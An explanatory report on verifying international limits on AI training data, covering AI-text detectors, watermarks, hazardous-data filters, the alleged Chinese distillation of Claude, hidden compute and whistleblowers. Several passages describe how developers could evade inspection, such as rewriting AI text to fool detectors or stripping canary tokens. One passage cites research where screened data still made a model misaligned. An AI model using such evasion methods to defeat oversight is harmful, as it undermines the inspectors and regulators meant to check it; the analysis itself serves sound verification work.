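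Above all, the sample has to come from the data that the model was trained on, and the developer must not know in advance which documents the inspectors will choose. The hashes from a proof of training data help with both. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging them in a tree, so that the developer can hand over only the chosen documents and the inspector can still confirm that each belongs to the committed dataset. Without a proof that links this dataset to the model, the inspectors could spend two weeks reading data that the model was never trained on.

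### Trade secrets, personal data and dangerous documents

The proof of training data requires a developer to hand over its model, along with its data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector will keep them safe. They suggest, as a future improvement, that the developer give the inspector only hashes of the files and bring the files themselves to an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs would protect the data and the model, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that they don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

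Under the draft treaty, inspectors would examine data under supervision, with a log of what they looked at and safeguards against copying. They could not take data or storage devices away. These rules are meant to protect personal and medical details, bank records, classified material and trade secrets. But another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments, without filtering. On a plain reading, that would include any checkpoints the body had asked for, so each government could obtain the other country's best models. Few developers would accept this, and the negotiators would have to narrow the article.

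Searching training data for hazardous material is itself risky. Inspectors who pick out the most dangerous virology papers from billions of documents have assembled the collection that a weapons programme would want. If they then rerun part of the training on those papers, they may also produce a model that has learned from them.

Nuclear inspections are a partial precedent. Scher and colleagues note that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency have a duty of confidentiality and face criminal penalties for leaks. Inspectors could also work in secure research environments like those in the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, if the technology develops favourably, an AI system trusted by both sides could run sensitive model evaluations and report only the result. A similar system could read a dataset first, and a handful of virologists with security clearance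 could then review what it flagged.

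## Can an inspector recognise restricted data?

Reading a sample of documents helps only if inspectors can tell which ones are restricted. Even if a proof of training data has shown that they hold the dataset the model was trained on, they still have to work out whether AI wrote a document, which model wrote it and whether its subject is prohibited. With current tools, they could reasonably estimate what share of an honest developer's dataset is AI-generated and what share is code. They would struggle to identify the generator model without its owner's help, and a search for rare hazardous documents would produce mostly false alarms.

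### Detecting AI-generated text

Scher suggests that if an agreement limits AI-generated data, inspectors could run AI-text detectors on the training data. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since AI-generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. They run a model on the text, average a predictability score over all the tokens, and flag the text if the average passes a threshold. Binoculars, an open detector, compares the scores of two related models. Other detectors, such as the commercial product Pangram, are classifiers trained on labelled human and AI text.

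Longer texts are easier to judge because each token adds a little evidence. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive the number of tokens that a detector based on predictability needs. If human and AI scores vary equally widely and the tokens are independent,

*n* = (*a* × *s* ÷ *d*)²

where *d* is the gap between the average scores of AI and human tokens, *s* is how widely single tokens vary around those averages, and *a* depends on the accuracy required. To catch 80% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text, *a* is about 3.17. If the gap is a quarter of the spread, the detector needs about 160 tokens. Neighbouring tokens are related in practice, which raised the figure to about 300 in their simulation. A model that writes more like a person narrows the gap, and halving the gap quadruples the length needed.

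The table compares this with results on real text. Janga and Zhan tested passages from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model write new abstracts for 306 academic papers from 2013 to 2015 and compared them with the originals. Visokay and colleagues tested an open version of Pangram on text in several languages. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) trained a code detector mostly on Python puzzles and tested it on a mixture that included new programming languages and kinds of software.

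| Text | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of 10 tokens | Binoculars | About 5% | 11% |
| Passages of 200 tokens | Binoculars | About 5% | 59% |
| Academic abstracts | GPTZero (commercial) | 0% | 84% |
| Academic abstracts | Pangram (commercial) | 0% | 97% |
| Languages other than English | Pangram (open version) | About 1% | 36% |
| Computer code | Chauhan and Nur's | 24% | 94% |

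Commercial detectors can do very well on whole documents in ordinary English. In a small test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts and caught every text from three recent models. But they don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that, of 500 news articles Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, GPTZero classified 108 as human-written.

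Detectors can also perform worse on the web than on test collections. Visokay and colleagues set their open detector to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. On web pages from before 2022, nearly all of which must be human-written, it flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Website templates seem to have triggered many of these errors. The newest commercial version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages and caught 71% of the AI text in other languages, about twice as much as the open detector. But Pangram charges by the word, so an inspector would probably run it only on a sample.

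Code is harder to judge than prose because a programming language leaves the author fewer choices. Chauhan and Nur's detector scored 0.993 out of 1 on code like its training examples and 0.845 on the unfamiliar mixture. Another entry in the same contest, described in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026), scored 0.789. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) found that two specialised code detectors failed completely, labelling almost every program as AI-generated. Asking GPT-5-mini who wrote each program worked much better, with an accuracy of 76% to 96% depending on the generator. That test used only 18 human programs and rather old generators, so it is better evidence that detectors go out of date than that GPT-5-mini is a good inspector.

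Whether a detector is right about edited text depends on how the rule defines "AI-generated". When Karr and colleagues had the Gemini model polish human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero 38% to 49%. GPTZero missed at least half of them if the rule counts rephrased text as AI-generated, and Pangram was wrong about most of them if the rule exempts it. Neither score showed whether the model had supplied the ideas or only the wording. Machine translation probably poses the same difficulty. Counting doubtful cases as AI isn't a good solution, because both detectors then flagged many more of the pre-ChatGPT essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026).

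Rewriting AI text can greatly reduce detectors' accuracy. No detector can detect that a model selected a human-written document, because selection leaves the wording unchanged.

### Estimating the share in a whole corpus

Inspectors can measure the AI-generated share of a corpus without classifying every document correctly, as long as they know how often the detector errs. The percentage of documents it flags is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, so

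share = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector catches 70% of AI documents and flags 2% of human ones. If it flags 8.8% of a corpus, the AI-generated share is (8.8 − 2) ÷ (70 − 2), or 10%. This estimate is exact even though the detector misses 30% of AI documents and about a fifth of its flags are wrong. A sample of 100,000 documents would keep random error to a fraction of a percentage point. Visokay and colleagues' open detector processed about 30 pages a second, so it would take less than an hour to check that many. To check a cap measured in tokens, inspectors would also have to weight the documents by length.

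*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a related method that doesn't use flags. Researchers compared word frequencies in human and AI text, then looked for the mixture of the two that best fit a collection of peer reviews. If a word appears in 1% of human documents, 5% of AI documents and 1.4% of the collection, the AI share is about 10%. Using many words at once makes the estimate much more reliable. The researchers produced their AI examples by giving a model the instructions that human reviewers had received. For its AI examples, an inspector could ask for sample output from the developer's own generator.

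The estimate is reliable only if the error rates are right for this particular corpus. If the false-positive rate in the example were 4.5% and the inspectors still assumed 2%, a developer whose corpus was exactly 10% AI text would appear to be at 13.3%. Inspectors can use old web pages to check the false-positive rate, but nobody has an equally good way to check how much AI text a detector misses. Across the test collections that Visokay and colleagues used, the open detector caught between 66% and 100% of English text that AI had written or edited. When false positives are rare, that range alone makes the highest estimate of the share of AI text about one and a half times the lowest.

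A developer who wants to cheat can rewrite AI-generated text so that the detector catches less of it than the inspector assumes. If rewriting halved the detection rate to 35%, a corpus that was 20% AI-generated would produce an estimate of 9.7% and pass a 10% cap. The method therefore suits monitoring developers who broadly comply. It provides weak evidence about a developer with a reason to hide AI text, whose records and computing logs would be more useful.

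### Watermarks

To enforce a limit on which models may generate data, inspectors have to identify the generator, and they can't do that reliably from style. Chauhan and Nur also trained a classifier to label code as human-written or as the output of one of ten model families. It scored 0.345 out of 1, even after they corrected for the small number of AI examples. Different models train on much of the same code and solve problems in similar ways.

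A watermark makes identification easier by adding a hidden statistical pattern as the generator writes. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe one from Meta that builds on an earlier method:

1. A function combines a secret key with the last few tokens and gives every possible next token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key.
2. The generator picks the token with the largest value of *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to that token.
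3. To test a text, someone with the key recalculates *R* for each token and adds up −ln(1 − *R*).

In the earlier example, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. If the key gives them *R* values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the results are 0.37, 0.59 and 0.01, so the generator writes Sydney. Across all possible keys, the generator still writes Canberra 70% of the time, so the watermark doesn't favour any particular word.

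In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to the score on average, so a text of 400 tokens should score about 400, with a typical variation of 20. If marked text averages 1.3 per token, it will score about 520, which unmarked text of that length would almost never reach by chance. Inspectors can therefore set the false-positive rate exactly, whatever the author's language or style. The signal is weak where the model has little choice of words, as is often the case in code, calculations and plain facts, because a token with a probability near 1 is chosen whatever its *R* value.

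Watermarks are becoming common for legal reasons. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will mark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and several other large providers are doing the same. United Nations University reports that the marking applies worldwide to models launched from 2 August 2026 but does not yet cover older ones. Anthropic also plans to offer a detection service, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026).

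According to Anthropic's description, which Android Authority quotes, the company's key shows only how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, and can't identify another company's model or confirm that a person was the author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by people could carry the mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. An inspector who found the mark would know which company's model had handled the document but would still need records to learn what the model had done.

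A watermark is thus good evidence that a developer used a prohibited generator, but its absence is weak evidence that they didn't. Whoever runs a model controls how it picks tokens, so the user of an open-weight model can leave the watermark out. So can a developer who generates text in-house, unless the law requires watermarks on that text too. A regulator could require all AI-generated training data to carry an approved generator's watermark, but inspectors would still need ordinary detectors to find AI text without one.

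### Traces in the student model

According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), Sander and other researchers showed in 2024 that a student model distilled from a watermarked generator keeps a statistical trace tied to that generator's key. The student learns to imitate the generator's choices, so it slightly favours tokens to which the key gives high numbers. Researchers call a watermark that leaves such a trace "radioactive". Inspectors can check for the trace by having the student write new text and scoring it with the key.

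The test gives inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's dataset, so it can help them catch a developer who has left files out. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the test can identify fine-tuning on watermarked output with high confidence. It takes about 1,000 questions if the tester can only query the model, which might be difficult for a rival company but not for an inspector with access to the model. Sander, Chang and colleagues report that TextSeal's watermark also passes to student models, and they extended the test to reasoning traces, which matter most for a limit on strong generators.

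A generator can leave a detectable mark on a student model without writing any of its training text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a model only scored the student's answers, but the student still picked up a detectable pattern in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. Inspectors could use this pattern to enforce a rule on models that act as judges in reinforcement learning, where there may be no generated documents to read. The pattern was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

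All these tests work only if the watermark was in place before the student was trained. Watermarked text will also spread across the web, so a model trained on recent pages might pick up a faint trace of the watermark without its developer intending it. Inspectors would need to know how strong a trace ordinary web text leaves before treating a trace as a violation.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

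Without a watermark, inspectors can compare the models' parameters. Two models trained separately start from different random parameters, so their parameters should show no particular relation. A fine-tuned copy stays fairly close to its original. Inspectors can use a statistical test to check whether two models are more alike than models known to be unrelated. This could reveal that a developer had secretly started from a prohibited model. It wouldn't reveal distillation into a model with its own starting parameters, because that model learns from the generator's answers without copying its parameters.

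To detect distillation, inspectors would have to compare the models' answers. Suppose unrelated models give the same answer as the generator to 300 of 1,000 open-ended questions, and the suspect model does so on 360. If the questions are independent, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. But it could also have an innocent cause. The two developers may have bought the same training data, or the suspect model may have learned from the generator's text on public websites. The result would justify asking the suspect model's developer for records, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

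| Test | What it can show | What the generator's owner must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the data | The generator wrote or edited a document | Marked output, and the key or a checking service |
| Watermark trace in the student | The student learned from the generator's output | The same, with marking in place before the student's training |
| Comparison of parameters | The student began as a copy of the generator | The generator's parameters, which are already public for open-weight models |
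| Comparison of answers | The student resembles the generator unusually closely | Permission to question the generator |

Model owners have good reason to help inspectors if they suspect a rival of copying, but not if they secretly supplied the data or generated it for their own use with an unapproved model. Companies watch for customers who seem to be collecting answers to train a competing model, so the companies' logs may be more useful to inspectors than any of these tests.

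### Finding one hazardous document in 10,000

To enforce a limit on domains, inspectors need a classifier that recognises the subject of the data. A common subject is fairly easy to measure. Scher suggests checking the possible 5% limit on code by classifying the verified training data as code or non-code. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of code and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a corpus that is 5% code, 83% of the data it flagged would be code, and inspectors could correct the total with the formula used for AI-generated text.

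Rare subjects are much harder. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a corpus's 10 billion documents is hazardous, which makes a million. The same classifier would find 950,000 of them and miss 50,000. It would also flag 1% of the harmless documents, which is about 100 million. The share of flags that are right is

*c* × *p* ÷ (*c* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the hazardous share of the corpus, *c* is the share of hazardous documents caught and *f* is the share of harmless documents wrongly flagged. Here it comes to 0.94%, so more than 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms.

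False positives matter less to a developer than to an inspector. A developer could delete everything flagged and lose only about 1% of the corpus, although that might include much of its biology data. But an inspector can't accuse anyone based on a flag that is almost always wrong.

A slower second stage can re-examine only the flagged documents, as in the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline. The table assumes that all stages are equally accurate and that their errors are independent.

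| Stage | Documents examined | Hazardous documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 billion | 950,000 | 100 million | 0.9% |
| Second | 101 million | 902,500 | 1 million | 47% |
| Third | 1.9 million | 857,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

The second stage makes the flags about 50 times more reliable, but it raises the number of missed documents from 50,000 to 97,500, and the third raises it to about 143,000. A sensible system would therefore have a first stage that misses very little, even if that means more false alarms. A specialist who read 200 documents a day would need about 40 years to review everything still flagged after the second stage, but inspectors could read a few hundred of those documents at random. If nearly half were hazardous, they would know that the developer hadn't filtered the data properly.

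The assumption of independent errors is optimistic. If one classifier wrongly flags a vaccine paper, the next may well do the same, because both react to the same terms. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless documents it received, only about 4% of its flags would be right. Combining tools that work differently helps. Visokay and colleagues found this with AI-text detectors. Of 1.77 million pages from before 2022, a trained classifier and Binoculars both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their false alarms were unrelated. Two versions of Pangram, by contrast, tended to miss the same AI text.

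The inspector's job is even harder if the developer has already filtered the data. If the first classifier removed everything it flagged, the 50,000 hazardous documents left are the ones it can't recognise, so running it again would find nothing. A different classifier of equal accuracy would flag 47,500 of them, along with 99 million harmless documents. A rule that no hazardous document may remain is therefore nearly impossible to check, but inspectors can easily check a rule that developers must apply an approved filter, by running that filter on the dataset to see whether it still flags anything.

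Passing the filter would not prove that the data is safe. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Canary tokens

People who write hazardous documents could spare inspectors some of this guesswork by adding the canary tokens that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. Each token would be a random string registered with a regulator, who would privately tell developers which strings to scan for. A long random string practically never occurs by accident, so the scan would produce almost no false alarms. Scanning for strings also takes far less computation than running a classifier.

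The token keeps a document out of a model only if the developer scans for it and excludes the document. A developer who wants hazardous material could use the list of tokens to find such documents, then delete the tokens. Honest developers could also miss documents, because a copy on another website may lack the token and a generator that rephrases the text will probably drop it. Most hazardous papers already online have no token.

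An inspector who has the dataset can run the same search. A registered token would be much firmer evidence than a classifier's flag, because it would show that the developer had skipped the scan or done it badly. If the search found no tokens, the inspector would know only that no marked copy remained.

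## What happens when some developers do not follow the rules?

Inspectors can examine a dataset only if its developer cooperates or a government forces it to. A dispute between American and Chinese AI companies gives some idea of what happens otherwise. Leading American developers forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models, which is in effect a private rule about which models may generate training data. They accuse Chinese rivals of breaking this rule on a huge scale.

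### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their own models on answers from Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it believes the companies got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

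According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. An inspector who searched the resulting dataset for documents written by Claude might find none.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a House committee that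 DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The reported numbers then grew. In a June letter, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang reported on the letter for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). It is unclear whether that total includes the 28.8 million.

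The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

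Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. China's foreign ministry called the US accusations unfounded. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for Global Times, that the country's commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

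Chen and Li complain that the agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did list the models that each company had supposedly distilled, but some of the dates are inconsistent. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions or made a mistake.

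Anthropic's account is more detailed, but it comes from a competitor and outsiders can't check the logs. Chinese companies probably collected a great deal of output from American models, but how much this improved their own models is much less certain.

### Weak legal tools

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce developers' contracts that ban training competing models. Copyright protects human authors, so a developer probably doesn't own its model's output, and several developers claim no ownership of it in their terms. Some courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law allows people to copy. Terms that restrict competition may also conflict with antitrust law.

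Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer posts a model's answers on a public website, a rival who never agreed to the contract can collect them and train on them. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds other areas of law little better. Trade secret law protects information that a company makes a reasonable effort to keep secret, but anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers. A claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained the model's full hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj saw no evidence of this in July, but the three agencies have since alleged that Chinese companies extracted reasoning from American models. If the agencies can prove this, and ordinary customers could not see the reasoning,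 a trade secret claim might have a better chance.

The most promising law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, using a permitted account for a forbidden purpose has generally not violated it. Someone who returns under a false identity after the provider cuts them off might well violate it. Sokhansanj therefore wants the government to pursue fraudulent access rather than distillation itself. But that approach would miss a developer who bought the same answers from someone else.

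The government could also punish companies directly. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends considering sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. The government has been reluctant to use the list. In June, Reuters reported that it had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. According to Uren, it held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had listed no one over distillation as of mid-October.

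A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, dated 15 April, would make sanctions easier to apply. According to a summary by FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, the government would assess foreign attempts to extract capabilities from closed American models, publish a list of those responsible, and gain authority to sanction them or add them to the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later, by 43 votes to 0 according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

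The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in principle but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad and relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Under that definition, a company could change who counts as an attacker by rewriting its terms, even though courts might refuse to enforce those terms in a private lawsuit. The bill covers only foreign extraction from closed American models, so it would not stop American developers from distilling each other's models.

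### The charge of inconsistency

The developers who object to distillation trained their own models on other people's writing, mostly without permission. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of inconsistency. On 1 September the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. It argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without a licence. About a week later, the three security agencies described Chinese companies' training on the output of American models as malicious.

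The charge is hard to answer if the complaint is that distillers took something valuable without paying. Defenders can object that the distillers used false accounts to get the text, but that objection would not apply if the distillers bought the text from a legitimate customer.

The charge has less force against a safety argument, because training on a newspaper archive doesn't give a model the abilities of the world's best AI programmer. But a safety rule would have to apply to everyone. If distillation is dangerous because of what the student model can do afterward, the developer's country is at most part of the problem. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, and China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

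### Commercial harm and dangerous capability

One way to separate the two complaints is to ask whether the objection would disappear if the distiller paid. According to the agencies, DeepSeek collected answers on legal work, coaching and creative writing. A licence fee would settle most of that dispute, but not a dispute about a model that had learned to break into computer systems.

Anthropic makes the safety argument too, saying that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that the danger multiplies if the developer publishes the model's parameters. In its June letter, Anthropic warned that Alibaba's campaign would help China match the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Anthropic had released that model only to selected organisations. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that harmless answers can make a weaker model more hazardous, which supports part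 of this argument. A company that collected only coding answers could still make its model better at cyberattacks.

A ban on copying rivals' models would be a poor safety rule. It would do nothing about a developer that reached the same hacking ability without copying, or about an American company that published a dangerous model for anyone to download. It would also prevent harmless copying, such as training a small model to write polite customer emails.

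### How much does distillation help?

Some sceptics think distillation adds little. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well but gained little ability outside the tasks they had trained on. Sokhansanj argues only that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to models near the frontier. The essay notes that DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models, had far fewer exchanges with Claude than the other two companies Anthropic accused in February.

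The number of exchanges is a weak guide, though. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would equal almost a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil its own R1 into smaller models, and those models became much better at mathematics. The 2023 study also predates models that write out long reasoning.

Distillation can clearly help a small model catch up with a much stronger one, but there is little public evidence on what it adds to a large model whose developer already has a capable team and its own reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Only the accused companies can train the same model with and without the disputed data. Sokhansanj suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, study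 whether distillation improves dangerous abilities and whether open-weight models already provide the same help.

A cap on AI-generated text would hardly affect distillation of this kind, and only a rule about the generator model would cover it. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The original 16 million would make up about 0.2%.

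### What inspectors cannot reach

An agreement could not recall copies of datasets that have already been published. For example, the K2 Team released K2-Horizon's training data, including trillions of synthetic tokens, and developers outside the rules could keep using it indefinitely. This data should become less useful as frontier models improve, because it reflects the capabilities of the older models that generated it. Restricting new data would therefore still have some value.

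Open-weight generators are a bigger problem because they can keep producing new data. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, writes that the release of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 made a year of unresolved policy debate urgent. The three agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, anyone can now download a model that learned from Fable 5 and use it to write training data without an Anthropic account or any monitoring. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, so copies are easy to keep and hide.

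Some governments may never join an agreement, or may join but keep inspectors out of military sites. *The Closing Window* suggests that diplomatic pressure, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to deal with a few such countries, unless they hold a lot of AI chips. Researchers could also move to these countries to escape restrictions at home. According to the paper, a state's refusal of inspections can be reversed, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. That is a reason to control releases early, even while some governments still refuse to take part.

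Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. These could run on smuggled chips or on chips that governments stockpiled before an agreement. AI research needs little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips.

Research on better training data can be just as small. One of the training runs with which Niklaus and colleagues compared kinds of rephrased text takes about

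6 × (1.2 × 10⁹) × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could do more than 60 such runs in a week. A secret team could therefore learn a lot about which data works best without using a monitored site.

### What monitored sites can still prevent

Scher points out that a secret team that found a better training recipe would then want to use it in a large training run, and that the largest data centres are the most likely to be inspected. If inspectors review the training there, the team can't use its discovery at full scale. Scher makes this argument about new algorithms, but it applies equally to restricted data if inspectors can confirm which data a run used.

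The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would need, assuming the same rate per chip and enough skill to run them efficiently.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match the largest runs of 2025, about 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 2 years | About 190 years |
| 1,000 | 11 days | About 3 years |
| 10,000 | 27 hours | 16 weeks |

A country with 1,000 hidden chips could break the treaty's limit in under two weeks, but would take years to match a run that leading companies had already completed. Monitoring the big sites would therefore greatly slow a country that broke the rules, unless it had hidden 10,000 chips. Better data would shorten these times. If a hidden team found methods that made training ten times more efficient, it could match the companies' earlier runs with 1,000 chips in about four months.

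Monitoring large computing sites offers much less protection against models gaining hazardous knowledge, because a small cluster is enough to fine-tune a model on a few thousand papers. Inspectors at the large sites would also struggle to spot an improvement that came only from choosing better documents. An agreement could partly address this by limiting the largest training runs to datasets that inspectors had registered in advance and requiring approval for any changes.

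### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding secret projects. Payments to whistleblowers would be modelled on an American programme for financial crime that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, protects them from retaliation and lets them stay anonymous. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families, which might matter more than money to someone working in a secret state laboratory.

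The people who prepare training data are well placed to report violations, because they know where the data came from and which sources their managers asked them to leave out of the records. But a report becomes less likely as a project gets smaller. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 100 people know, but only 4% if two people know. A government would also choose people it considered loyal for such a project, so the true chances could be lower.

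Intelligence agencies can look for the people and money behind a project. Scher guesses that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance frontier AI, few enough for agencies to notice when several leading ones stop publishing or change jobs. Agencies can also look for chip rentals and unusual hiring. To find restricted data, they might look for a company that has no medical products but is hiring virologists to write thousands of questions.

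AI research is harder to detect than a nuclear programme, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace. If AI systems take over the research, watching human experts will become much less useful. Scher argues that an agreement is easier to verify if governments reach it before that happens.

Rules can reduce violations even when detection is imperfect. Most companies would stop doing research that could send their staff to prison, and investors would leave. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A hostile government running its own project would care much less about the penalties.

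Verifiers could also test new models for improvements that a developer's declared data and compute don't explain. This could reveal secret data work even if nobody had found the dataset. A surprising score would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove secret data work, and verifiers can't test a model that its developer keeps secret.

### Monitoring by model providers

A company that runs a closed model sees every request, so it can sometimes detect distillation while it is happening. An individual account may look ordinary. In the campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June, accounts averaged no more than about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. The clearest signs come from comparing accounts. Anthropic describes thousands of similar requests, all aimed at one narrow skill, from accounts that seem to act together.

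Sharing information between companies would help, because a distiller can spread its requests across several of them. The proposed Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would allow more sharing, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The measure is modest and doesn't depend on settling who owns a model's answers.

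But provider monitoring has a large gap, because developers can also get a model's outputs from resellers. Uren describes resellers who sell access to American models in China, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Their customers include students, professors and hobbyists, and some resellers also sell logs of these customers' conversations to AI developers. Because the questions come from real users, the provider has no pattern of distillation to detect. Uren doubts that anything short of a ban could close this market. The US government's temporary export controls on Anthropic's strongest models probably would have stopped distillation, but only by stopping almost everyone from using them.

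The three agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This is risky because a company could wrongly suspect a hospital or university laboratory, which would then get worse answers without knowing it. Blocking a suspicious account is safer because its owner would notice and could complain.

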